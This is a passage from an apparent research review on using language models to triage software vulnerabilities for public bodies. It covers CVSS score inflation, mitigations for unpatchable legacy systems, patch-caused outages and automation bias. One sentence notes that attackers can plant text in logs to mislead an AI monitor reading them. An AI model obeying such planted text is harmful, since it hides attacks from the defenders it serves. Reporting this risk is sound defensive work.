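Gemini's 60 percent may look worse than it is. Track* has the same repair schedule as Track but calls for closer watching, and it accounted for 5,364 of the 8,532 outcomes. The published counts don't separate those mild deferrals from deferrals of flaws that needed early repair.

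The results for the different employers matter most for public bodies. In the reference answers for the leisure center, 12 of the 384 flaws were rated Attend and none Act. For the power company, 16 were rated Act, 44 Attend and 136 Track*. The models barely distinguished between the two employers. Claude chose Act for 62 percent of outcomes in both cases. Gemini chose Track 65 percent of the time for the leisure center and 60 percent for the power company, compared with 96 and 48 percent in the reference answers.

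Gemini therefore erred in different directions for different organizations. It escalated too much for the leisure center. At least 3,637 of its 5,113 wrong deferrals were for the power company, because the other two organizations together had only 1,476 outcomes that it could have wrongly deferred. A parks department using such a model can mainly expect wasted work, while a municipal water or electricity utility has reason to worry about flaws left open too long.

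Some of these errors were on questions that did not need a model. Al Haddad and colleagues scored the answers to each question with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most cases of a category and is usually right when it names that category. Claude never scored above about 0.10 on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, which a program can partly look up in KEV. No model scored above 0.43 on the importance of the organization with any prompt, although the prompt described the employer. A team knows how important its own systems are and can enter that answer itself.

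Prompt style also made a large difference. On the exploitation question, GPT-4o mini scored 0.16 with bare instructions and 0.63 when the prompt included examples with the reasoning worked out. Gemini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.79. The table above averages over all twelve styles, so a team that chose its prompt well would probably have got better results than these averages.

### Severity scores from short descriptions

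A larger test used stronger models on a narrower task. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight answers that determine a CVSS score. They withheld the CVE number and everything else in the record. GPT-5 did best, matching 79 percent of the published answers. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have matched 57 percent.

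| CVSS question | GPT-5 | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | 88% | 73% |
| Complexity of the attack | 85% | 84% |
| Privileges required | 72% | 50% |
| Action by a user | 89% | 63% |
| Spread beyond the component | 77% | 68% |
| Harm to confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Harm to integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Harm to availability | 68% | 40% |

GPT-5 clearly got useful information from the descriptions, except on attack complexity, where it gained less than a point. But a score depends on all eight answers, and one wrong answer can move a flaw into another severity band.

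Jafarikhah and colleagues did not report whether the resulting scores were too high or too low overall. Several common mistakes would raise a score. Models often said that an attack needed no user action when it did, or that it could be carried out over a network when it had to be local. But most models also said too often that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component, which lowers a score.

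The six models tended to fail on the same CVEs, so combining their answers helped little. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained several kinds of program to combine them, and the best combination for each question raised average accuracy from 78.6 percent for GPT-5 alone to 79.5 percent. The largest gain, about three points, was on whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If a small team asks a second model to confirm an answer, agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the answer is right, because both models may have made the same guess about details missing from the description.

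The paper's figures for how often the models' errors overlap are hard to interpret. It reports that all six models were wrong on 28.7 percent of CVEs for availability and 17.9 percent for attack complexity. But GPT-5 alone was wrong on 15.3 percent for attack complexity, so all six can't have been wrong on 17.9 percent of the same dataset. The small gain from combining the models is better evidence that they share errors.

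A third set of results does show the overall direction, with scores that were 0.33 points too high on average. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. Training took two and a half hours on one Apple chip, so a public body could run such a tool without sending anything to an AI company. The model chose the right severity level for 69.9 percent of the CVEs and got all eight answers used to calculate the score right for 48.8 percent.

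The errors were most serious at the top of the scale. The model rated 7,568 flaws critical (9.0 or above), while government analysts had rated 4,800 that high, and fewer than half of its critical ratings were correct. It also rated about 1,100 of those 4,800 flaws below critical. A model can thus inflate severity on average and still wrongly defer many of the worst flaws. At the other end, it correctly rated only 11 percent of the low-severity flaws.

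Dixit and colleagues found the same upward bias in logistic regression, an older statistical method than language models that works from the words in a description. When it answered the eight questions and a program computed the score, the result was 0.33 points too high on average. A different method that predicted the score directly was only 0.08 points too high.

The likely reason is that common answers to several CVSS questions are also the severe ones. For instance, most published flaws allow an attack over a network, and most attacks have low complexity. If a terse description omits the condition that makes a flaw less serious, a program that supplies the usual answer will tend to score it too high. Phi-3.5-mini gave 9.8, the most common critical score, to 20 percent of the flaws, about twice the correct share. It rated CVE-2024-0003 as critical although an attacker would need elevated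 privileges, which the short description did not make clear.

### Why low severity disappears

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested whether longer reports solve the problem of missing detail, using 240 public reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. These reports include steps to reproduce the flaw and the researcher's own account of the harm. The software's vendor and the researcher had agreed on the eight CVSS answers for each report.

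Feng and colleagues tested eight models with up to four prompt styles each, for a total of 30 combinations. The two best combinations, one with GPT-4o and one with the largest Llama 3.1 model, each gave the right severity level for 49.58 percent of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17 percent. With only 240 reports, each result is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the models' advantage over a fixed answer was modest.

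Every combination rated at least 45 percent of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91 percent. When the prompt included an example report, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Depending on the combination, between 5 and 42 percent of answers were off by two or more severity levels, such as rating a low-severity flaw as high.

To find out why, Feng and colleagues compared the models' reasons with the agreed answers for four of the reports. One described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and the researcher added that the attacker could, for instance, plant a login key or a malicious web page. The agreed answer for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer chose "high". DeepSeek R1's stated reason was that overwriting files could let an attacker run code, which could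 expose data. A CVSS score should reflect the harm that the report substantiates, and the models had scored a possible later attack as if it had happened.

Researchers have a reason to write about such possibilities, since rewards on these platforms typically grow with severity. A council's technician will more often be working from a supplier's advisory, whose writer has different incentives, so models may not inflate the severity of those advisories to the same extent.

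The models also treated missing facts as the worst case. If a report doesn't state who can call a vulnerable function, the correct answer to where the attacker must be is "unknown". The models often flagged a report as incomplete but still gave it a higher severity. GPT-4o described its approach as conservative.

This helps explain why low scores almost vanished. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires confidence that no such route exists, and reports rarely contain evidence of that. A program that treats "unknown" as the dangerous answer applies the same assumption but leaves a visible record of it, so a technician can look for the missing fact, whereas she sees only a high score if the model's assumption is unstated.

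Another recurring mistake concerned whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. CVSS counts damage as spreading only if the attack crosses from one security authority to another. In the official specification's example, a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises every system file on a computer does not count, because Word and the files fall under the same authority. All eight models classified it as spreading, apparently because the damage was so great. Classifying damage as spreading changes the formula and raises the score.

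Some errors were arithmetic mistakes. For a set of answers worth exactly 10.0, both DeepSeek R1 and the largest Llama model gave a score of 9.8. The untrained version of Phi-3.5-mini was far worse. In a sample of 2,000 CVEs, Dixit and colleagues found that its stated score matched its own eight answers only 3.4 percent of the time. A team can remove these errors by having an ordinary program calculate the score.

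It is less clear how far better instructions can correct the other mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that changing the prompt moved the large models' accuracy by only about five points, and concluded that the prompt was not what limited accuracy. But they deliberately kept the CVSS rules out of their prompt examples. Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, put expert scoring rules into the prompt, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the CVSS questions rose from 59 to over 82 percent. They used shorter descriptions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a team should at least give the model the official definitions before concluding that it can't apply them. Definitions can correct a misunderstanding about spreading damage, but they can't supply facts missing from the vulnerability report.

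The models' tendency to assume a chain of attacks is also sometimes reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks observed Anthropic's Mythos Preview combining low-severity flaws into high-severity attacks. A model that raises a flaw's score because of such a chain may break the CVSS rules but still identify a real danger. Describing the chain in a separate note would be more useful, because someone could then check whether it works on the team's own network.

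### What inflation costs a team with fixed hours

Some tendency to overrate the urgency of flaws seems reasonable, because a missed flaw can cost far more than an unnecessary repair. If p is the chance that waiting leads to a break-in, L is the cost of that break-in and c is the cost of repairing early, a team with time to spare should repair early whenever p × L is greater than c. If a break-in costs a thousand times as much as an early repair, even a 0.2 percent chance is enough to justify the repair.

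That reasoning fails once the team has no spare hours. Repairing one flaw early then prolongs the risk from another that has to wait, so a wrong escalation can lead the team to defer a flaw it should have fixed first.

Suppose the technicians at the leisure center in Al Haddad and colleagues' test face all 384 flaws and have time for 20 early repairs. By the reference answers, 12 flaws need early repair, so the technicians could fix them all. Claude 3 Haiku would have labeled about 240 flaws Act. Even if those included all 12, technicians who chose 20 of the 240 at random would fix, on average, only one of the 12.

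Gemini's list of flaws rated Attend or Act would have been much shorter, at about 48. If that list contained all 12, a random choice of 20 would include five of them on average. Technicians wouldn't choose at random, and they might order the list with EPSS or their own knowledge. But then the useful triage would come from that second step, and the model would have done little more than remove some of the flaws.

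Feng and colleagues warn that inflation "silently reorders the remediation queue". The inflation in their test was uneven, so low-severity reports moved up among the medium and high ones that belonged there. If a model instead added exactly one point to every score, the order would stay the same, and a team working from the top of the list would lose nothing.

Inflating every score equally would keep the list in the same order, but it would still harm a team that uses fixed thresholds or deadlines. If the policy is to patch everything rated high within two weeks, an extra point on every score adds all the flaws that should have scored between 6.0 and 6.9. That could be more work than the team can do in time.

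### How far to trust the tests

All these error rates assume that the reference answers are correct, and experts often disagree about them. Feng and colleagues compared the Huntr score with the one in the US government's National Vulnerability Database for four reports, and the two differed on three. For a website that let users change an account's email address without entering a password, Huntr's score was 8.1 (high) and the government's was 3.5 (low), so a model that answered "medium" would have been wrong by both standards. Huntr had counted a possible takeover of the account, which the researcher never claimed.

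CISA's Vulnrichment data has similar problems. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues) cites CVE-2019-2861, for which Vulnrichment recorded no exploitation and no public demonstration of an attack, although Exploit-DB, a public collection of attack code, had an entry for the vulnerability. A model scored against Vulnrichment would have been marked wrong for correctly reporting that demonstration.

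Individual assessors aren't consistent either. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment by Wunder and colleagues in which 68 percent of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again, so nobody should expect a model to match a single set of reference answers completely. When a model is 50 percent accurate, the answers counted as wrong reflect both its mistakes and disagreements among people, and Feng and colleagues note that no existing benchmark can separate the two.

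Disputed answers are a weaker explanation for the upward lean, because random disagreement would make models look too low about as often as too high. The lean appeared against answers from CISA, the National Vulnerability Database, and vendors and researchers on Huntr. All three sets of answers would have to be too low for the models to be right on average. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the models overestimate.

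The tests also contain few of the flaws that matter most. Even for the power company, only 60 of the 384 flaws deserved Attend or Act, and for the leisure center only 12 did. Each model's 41,472 outcomes came from asking about the same 384 flaws 108 times, so they are good evidence of how a model varies between prompts and runs but poor evidence of how it would treat other serious flaws.

A model may also do well in a test by recalling published scores, which it can't do for a flaw that has just been disclosed. Developers train language models on public text, which may include old CVE records with their scores. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added the CVE number to the prompt in a trial with 1,000 flaws, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the published scores. Removing the number reduces this problem, but a model may still recognize a flaw from its description.

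Al Haddad and colleagues looked for this effect in the study that discusses CVE-2019-2861. They split 384 CVEs equally into those published before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ended. If the models relied on memory, they should have done better on the older flaws, but their average F1 score was slightly lower on those (0.393) than on the newer ones (0.437).

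The difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value was 0.075, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even that figure is doubtful, because the test treated 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent, although they involved only three models and the same flaws.

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that training data full of outdated and conflicting reports may have confused the models about older flaws. Ullah and colleagues, in their review of 23 studies, think the result points to differences between older and newer records. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compared two different sets of flaws. It gives some reassurance that memory didn't inflate the results for these three models, but none about GPT-5 or other models it didn't include.

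Ullah and colleagues found that only seven of the 23 studies had made code, data or prompts public, so outsiders can't rerun most of the experiments. None of the 23 compared a model with human analysts in a controlled test that measured the analysts' decisions, so it is unknown whether two tired technicians working through a long list would have made fewer mistakes than the models.

Ullah and colleagues advise treating reported accuracy as an upper bound. This is sensible when the same system is used on new flaws, which it can't have memorized, but too pessimistic as a forecast for later models or better prompts.

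### What newer models change

Feng and colleagues also tried two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports: three whose scoring they had examined closely and the one about the missing password check. Opus had the CVSS specification and a calculation tool, and it computed every score correctly. It also answered the question about Microsoft Word correctly, though it may have memorized the example from the specification.

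Opus still inflated the score for the report about changing an email address, rating the flaw 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could use the new address to reset the password and take over the account. The researchers then had a model rewrite the report in a fixed form that separated what the reporter had shown from what they only claimed, and listed the missing facts. Opus scored the flaw in this version 4.2, closer to the government's 3.5. Feng and colleagues remark that a stronger model is also better at constructing plausible attack chains.

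The prompt in this trial let the models mark an answer as undetermined. On all three reports about software libraries, both models did this for where the attacker must be and what privileges the attack requires. With the rewritten reports, Haiku marked 26 of its 32 answers as undetermined, up from 10. Marking them that way may be justified, but a small team would have to look up most of the answers itself.

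Four reports are far too few to estimate either model's error rate. They do show that one of 2026's stronger models can still make a mistake that the older models made, and that the form of the report affects how severe the mistake is.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* gives more encouraging evidence. It reports that the company's code-scanning tool cut the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90 percent during a trial period. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the remaining rate could be 5 percent or 0.5 percent. The tool also works from source code, which can contain facts that a short CVE description omits. A council rarely has the source code of its tax or permit software, so a model helping it with triage would usually have much less information.

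## Do AI-recommended mitigations work on systems that cannot be patched?

Nobody appears to have published a test in which they applied a model's recommended mitigation to a legacy system and then attacked it. Researchers have measured how well models repair source code and how closely the models' written advice resembles an expert's. The nearest evidence comes from the most demanding of the repair tests. The three best AI agents nearly always stopped the attack they had been given, but 16 to 23 percent of those repairs failed against variations of it.

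### How many legacy systems governments run

The UK government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 of its legacy systems were to attack, according to *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, a January 2025 statement by the National Audit Office (NAO). Computing's *UK ‘falling significantly behind’ cybersecurity goals, NAO* adds that 63 of the 228 were rated red, meaning that operational and security failures were both likely and damaging. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* cites a later count from the think tank Re:State of 319 central government systems. Nearly a quarter were red, which is probably more than 70 systems but a slightly smaller share than before.

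These counts include only the systems that departments know about and have assessed. About 15 percent of UK public bodies can't accurately describe their legacy technology, City AM reports. According to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, 28 percent of public sector systems are legacy systems. The responsible department does not hold central information on all the plans for dealing with the riskiest of these systems.

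For *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office asked 24 federal agencies to each name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernize. It scored the 69 systems they named and picked out the worst 11. Seven of those had known vulnerabilities, and four ran on unsupported hardware or software. The Environmental Protection Agency's 51-year-old system has vulnerabilities that the agency can't fix without modernizing it, which it plans to finish in December 2028. Because the agencies chose their worst cases, these figures don't show how common such systems are.

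The most recent official count of legacy systems is the Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026), which examined ten state agencies. It classed 24 percent of their applications, 24 percent of their operating systems and 49 percent of their hardware devices as legacy. Of the 195 legacy applications, 148 were key business applications. The auditors relied on what the agencies told them, and some of the inventories were incomplete. The agencies include the police and the water corporation, so the figures may not apply to a small town hall.

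### Why there may be no patch to install

The supplier may have closed or stopped issuing patches for a product it considers obsolete. Half of the South Australian agencies paid for extended support, but this covers only some critical flaws in the operating system and leaves many other vulnerabilities open. The applications running on it may have no support.

In other cases a patch exists but the office can't safely use it. An old application may run only on an old version of Windows, so upgrading Windows would break it. The South Australian auditors found that such dependencies often delayed replacements. Staff may also lack the skills to recover the system if something goes wrong. South Australia's child protection department has used its case management system since 2009 and depends on a few people who understand it.

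Industrial equipment adds physical risks. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) discusses operational technology, the computers that control machinery such as pumps and power switches. Patching these systems can require a planned shutdown and long tests to check that the equipment still operates safely. A water utility, for example, can't restart a pump controller in the middle of the day to install a Microsoft update. The equipment's maker may also have approved only one configuration.

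A patch can also fail to fix the flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review written partly at NIST, cites a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. AI-written repairs and mitigations are therefore alternatives to human work that is also imperfect.

### What can take the place of a patch

The main mitigations differ in what they stop and in what they are likely to disrupt:

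| Mitigation | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the system from the internet | Direct attacks by strangers | Attacks from a compromised machine inside the office | Public services, home working, the supplier's remote access |
| Network isolation | Connections from all but a few chosen machines | Attacks from those machines, or through forgotten exceptions | Backups, printing, links to other systems |
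| Filtering attack traffic | Requests that match a known attack | Reworded attacks, and routes that bypass the filter | Legitimate requests that resemble an attack |
| Switching off a feature | Attacks that need the feature | Other flaws, and the same faulty code used elsewhere | Any work that depends on the feature |
| Tighter accounts | Misuse of stolen passwords and unnecessary privileges | Flaws that need no login | Automatic jobs that run under an old account |
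| Closer monitoring | Nothing until somebody responds | The vulnerability itself | Very little, but false alarms take up staff time |

Filtering needs the most precise knowledge of the attack. A filter in front of a web server rejects requests that match a set of patterns. The server still has the flaw, so an attacker who can write the same request differently may get through. If the traffic is encrypted, the filter must decrypt it before it can check the requests.

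The technician can isolate the server by blocking connections from most machines. She doesn't need to know how the attack works, but she does need to know which machines must still connect. If she blocks the backup server by mistake, backups may stop without her noticing until she needs one.

Most of these measures are justified by how they work, because few people have measured their effects. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defenses and found no measured outcome for isolating unpatchable systems or for least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs. Disconnecting an old server from the internet still makes sense, because strangers can no longer connect to it from there. But without measured outcomes, nobody can say how many break-ins isolation prevents once an office has added exceptions for suppliers and home workers.

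Some evidence supports related measures. Lbath and colleagues cite work in which removing unneeded parts of an operating system's core eliminated 50 to 85 percent of the code open to attack. The evidence on monitoring with language models is mixed. One vendor reported that 80 percent of its system's alerts were correct over 120 days, but in one scenario of a different test, AI triage missed at least 40 percent of attack alerts. An attacker can also plant text in a log to mislead the model reading it.

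Suppliers offer little help with choosing a mitigation. Huff and colleagues had eight analysts review the roughly 1,390 vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog in August 2025. For 13.4 percent, the supplier described a specific mitigation that a user could carry out. Another 5 percent came with advice too general to apply, and the rest had no advisory or one that offered no alternative to patching. A model that searches for the supplier's mitigation will therefore usually find none, even for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and will have to work one out from the flaw's description.

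### Advice that reads well and repairs that stop an attack

Several systems already write this kind of advice, but their developers have mostly tested its wording. *CVE-LLM* (2025) describes a model that assesses vulnerabilities in medical devices, which are often hard to patch. The developers measured how much the wording of its comments overlapped with reference comments, and had a security expert validate the assessments in use. *CyLens* (2025) scored remediation advice partly on its similarity to reference text and partly on whether the model picked the right advisory.

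Scores like these can be high for a useless mitigation. "Block outside connections to port 8080 on the records server" and "Block outside connections to port 8443 on the records server" differ by a single number, but if the vulnerable service uses port 8443, only the second helps. The scores can also be low for a sound mitigation that the expert did not choose.

Other developers have left the advice untested or relied on a person to review it. *RAVEN* (2026) presents a system that classifies web attacks and proposes responses, but leaves quantitative assessment of those responses to future work. In *AgenticVM* (2026), a model writes remediation advice from official sources, and a person must approve any action that could affect a live system. Requiring approval is sensible, but it helps only if that person can tell whether the advice would work.

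*RuleForge* (2026) describes much more thorough checks on a task close to filtering. Amazon's system writes rules that detect attempts in web traffic to exploit a particular CVE. Each rule must first correctly classify at least eight of ten made-up requests (seven malicious and three harmless). A second model then scores the rule, and the developers run it against five billion records of real traffic and compare the matches with lists of known malicious addresses. Finally, a security engineer reviews the rule.

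A council could copy the first and last of those steps, but it has far fewer than five billion records. The rules also only label traffic. A detection rule that misses two of seven attacks may still be useful because it raises an alarm for the other five, but a blocking rule with the same misses could let an attacker in.

The clearest results come from tests of repairs, where researchers can run a working exploit before and after the change. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models the source files containing 23 known flaws in Python software and asked them to find and patch each flaw. A patch counted as a success only if an exploit that worked on the original program failed on the patched one.

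The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired five of the 23, and the models averaged about 7 percent. Most failures came from misidentifying the flaw. Others came from patches that were incomplete or that the program could not apply. DeepSeek V3 reported no vulnerability in 87 percent of cases, though every file contained one. A small team would find that error especially hard to catch because it leaves them nothing to test.

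Newer agents do far better at stopping the exploit they are given. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The agents could read the whole program, run it and try the exploit, none of which Wang and colleagues' basic test allowed. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code to keep the agents from reproducing published patches from memory.

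They then made the test harder. For each flaw, they automatically generated variations of the exploit, typically more than 30, and a good repair had to stop them all. It also had to leave the program's output on ordinary input the same as a correct repair would. The three best agents scored as follows:

| Agent and model | Stopped the original exploit | Stopped every variation | Also preserved normal behavior |
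|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

A team that tested these repairs only against the original exploit would have accepted nearly all of them, although about two in five were faulty. Raising the spending limit fivefold barely improved the results. The figures probably overstate the failure rate for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose cases where the mistake was far from where the program crashed. Developers have also released stronger models since.

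In one case, the agent's repair stopped the original exploit but not a similar one. The flaw was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. A mistake in the part that prepares a program to run produced bad data, which caused a crash later when one of several routines read it. The agent added a check only to the routine that had crashed, so an exploit that used a different routine still worked.

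*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examined 810 AI-written patches that had failed its tests, and incomplete coverage was one of four kinds of failure. Human repairs can have the same weakness. The official patches for three flaws in the note-taking program Usememos also failed to stop the test exploit.

Results from live use look better. Lbath and colleagues report that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53 percent of its fixes. That figure comes from OpenAI and includes only fixes that somebody noticed were bad. A fix that misses an obscure attack route may stay in place for years without anyone knowing.

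All of these tests involve source code, which a council seldom has for its old commercial products. Open-source software is a promising exception, because Linux kernel maintainers accepted every fix that an agent called PortGPT had adapted from a newer version to an older one. A public body that runs outdated open-source software could perhaps pay a contractor to do similar work. If a product is closed and its supplier has gone, the public body can only change the product's settings and the environment around it.

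Researchers have not tested whether AI-recommended network changes, such as firewall rules, protect systems that cannot be patched. Lbath and colleagues excluded network configuration from their assessment of AI because it has no check of correctness comparable to running an exploit. A test can show whether an exploit crashes a program, but the right firewall rule differs from one network to the next.

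Huff and colleagues came closest to studying mitigations for unpatchable systems. They matched descriptions of exploits to a public catalog of attack techniques and the defenses against them. This produced 252 mitigations for 198 vulnerabilities. The most common by far was dividing the network into separate zones. They rated over half of the techniques highly effective, meaning the techniques should reliably block the exploit. These ratings are judgements, and they call for laboratory tests on representative equipment. The study therefore gives a team sensible ideas to consider, but no success rate for mitigations chosen by people or by models.

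### A filtering rule for a records server

Suppose a council keeps thirty years of planning records on a server whose supplier ended support in 2021 and will release no more patches. Staff search the records through a web page. According to a new CVE record, a remote attacker can read any file on the server by sending an altered request to the page that displays documents.

The council's technician gives a language model the CVE record, a published exploit and the inventory entry, which reads "records server, web interface, behind web filter". The model recommends a filter rule that rejects any request to the display page containing the characters attackers use to move out of the documents folder. She installs the rule and runs the exploit. It fails, so she closes the ticket.

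The server also has an older interface on another port, which the supplier set up for document scanners at two branch offices. It uses the same faulty code to open files. An attacker who has taken over a computer at one of the branches sends the same request to the older interface and downloads a file containing the database password.

The model's advice was reasonable given what it knew. It lacked these facts about the council:

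- The server had a second interface, which nobody had entered in the inventory.
- Traffic from the branch offices went straight to the server without passing through the filter.
- The scanners shared a network with computers that the public could use.
- The records program ran under an account that could read every file on the server.
- The branches had stopped scanning documents a year earlier, so the council could have closed the second interface at no cost.

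As with internet exposure, even a stronger model could not have deduced these facts. It might have prompted the technician to check whether the server had other interfaces, which would have been more useful than a better-written rule. She could have checked by listing the server's open ports. Her test covered only the route that the rule was written to block, the same limitation as trying only the original exploit in Shen and colleagues' study.

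If she had known the missing facts, she would probably have chosen differently. Closing the old port would have removed the second route, and restricting the program's account would have limited what an attacker could read through any other route. She might also have kept the filtering rule, since it stopped the published attack.

### When the fix causes the outage

A rushed fix can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. On November 17, 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. The agency said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a more specific cause, telling Fox News that patching PHP, a language behind many websites, had caused some systems to "not come back up". Governments had been hurrying to patch PHP after an alert in October.

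That was the only one of the month's major outages that anyone publicly attributed to security patching, according to the Associated Press reporters Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. They add that the PHP work had also led to some limited outages and delays elsewhere. The other large failures had different or less certain causes:

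- Microsoft traced its November 11 outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, so this may or may not have been a security matter.
- The Federal Aviation Administration had a malfunction in its own network on November 13 and stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours.
- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems on November 16.
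- Apple blamed an internal update for its disruption on November 17.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, so it would be wrong to blame the whole series on AI-driven patching. But the Microsoft case shows that a faulty fix can run for months before it causes trouble, so a first day without problems is weak evidence that a fix is safe.

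A fix can harm local bodies that had no part in it. Quinlan reports that the Microsoft outage cut many government organizations off from their email, and some from shared files and Teams. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security advised them to plan another way to communicate. Attackers also used the confusion to set up misspelled web addresses that delivered malware.

No one knows how often hurried fixes cause outages in small public bodies. Lbath and colleagues cite a loosely comparable case, in which 3 percent of automatic security updates to software components left developers unable to build their program. Developers see a failed build before it reaches users, but a council with no test copy of its permit system may not learn of an outage until residents call.

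Waiting for a perfectly safe time to apply a fix is also risky. Lbath and colleagues found that vulnerabilities added to the KEV catalog within 90 days of publication were typically added after only two to five days, so a team often has time to spend an evening testing a fix, but not much longer.

When choosing a mitigation for a legacy system, teams should give heavy weight to how easily they can undo it. A technician can usually remove a new firewall rule within minutes if it blocks the wrong people. Restarting or upgrading an unsupported server that has run untouched for years is much riskier, because the server may not start again and there may be no supplier to call.

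## Do security staff follow AI advice when it is wrong?

People sometimes follow AI advice that they could have recognized as wrong. In the experiments that measured this most directly, they did so about 8 to 35 percent of the time, but the participants were cadets, students and members of the public. In the most relevant study of working security analysts, they changed the AI's verdict on a third of their tickets, nearly always to a less alarming one. No published study appears to have measured how often staff accept a wrong patching priority.

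### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when there is no alert, without weighing contrary evidence. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission means acting on bad advice. For example, a council technician puts off a patch because a model labels the flaw as exploitable only by attackers with an account, although the supplier's advisory, open in another window, lists it as exploitable without one. An error of omission means failing to act because the system raised no alert. For example, the technician never opens the record of a flaw because the model left it off the morning's urgent list.

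Omission is probably the greater danger in triage. A wrongly escalated flaw produces a ticket, which gives someone a chance to notice the mistake, but a wrongly deferred flaw may leave nothing to review. Omission is also harder to study, because researchers have to detect something that people didn't do.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In the best-known experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even in a test where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. A technician who remembers one obviously wrong escalation might likewise ignore later ones that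 are sound.

A team can trust AI triage too little and too much at the same time. It may dispute every urgent rating that would require evening work, but never question the low-priority ratings.

### An AI label on a vulnerability report

*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to vulnerability triage, which found some aversion. After training, 57 master's students in computer science each received eight shortened advisories from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each advisory described a vulnerability and came with a recommendation to rate the likelihood of exploitation as medium or high.

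A label attributed each recommendation to either a human analyst with over 15 years of experience or an established machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. The researchers swapped medium and high in half of the recommendations, so the advice contradicted the Dutch center's own rating. They then recorded whether the student agreed with each recommendation.

The odds that a student disagreed were about 1.9 times as high when the label named the algorithm. Those odds were about 1.4 times as high when the advice was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The students therefore reacted more clearly to the label than to whether the advice was right.

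Students with some security experience had about half the other students' odds of disagreeing with the recommendations. Their experience may have made them more likely to agree, but the researchers found no sign that it helped them identify the wrong recommendations. This result is weaker than the total of 456 judgements suggests because it compares two small groups of students.

The aversion itself is also open to doubt. The human label described a veteran, so students may have been deferring to long experience. In the schedule for the first of the two classes, every recommendation labeled as human was "medium" and every one labeled as AI was "high," so reluctance to rate a flaw as high would have looked exactly like reluctance to trust an AI. The students also rated the AI's recommendations as no more biased than the human's.

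Van Gerwen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Whyte, which also suggests that the label affects trust. Its participants, who included military professionals, were averse to algorithmic intelligence in a cyber conflict scenario unless they believed humans were involved, even though the information was the same either way. Council staff might therefore question a priority marked "AI-generated" more than the same priority forwarded under a colleague's name.

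### Chatbot help on easy and hard questions

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 10 master's students who could use any language model with 11 who worked unaided. Both groups answered questions, modeled on a basic security certificate, about phishing, passwords, suspicious log-ins and choosing defenses.

The models helped most with routine questions. Among students with a model, 88 percent correctly identified one email as harmless, compared with 18 percent of those without. The advantage was less consistent on the hard questions. When the right answer was to share threat intelligence with other organizations, several students with a model chose a different defense.

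Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the models misled these students, who trusted them too much. That is plausible, but the study did not match each student's answer to the advice they received. A student who answered wrongly may have followed bad advice, ignored good advice or not asked for any, since some students did not use the model on some tasks.

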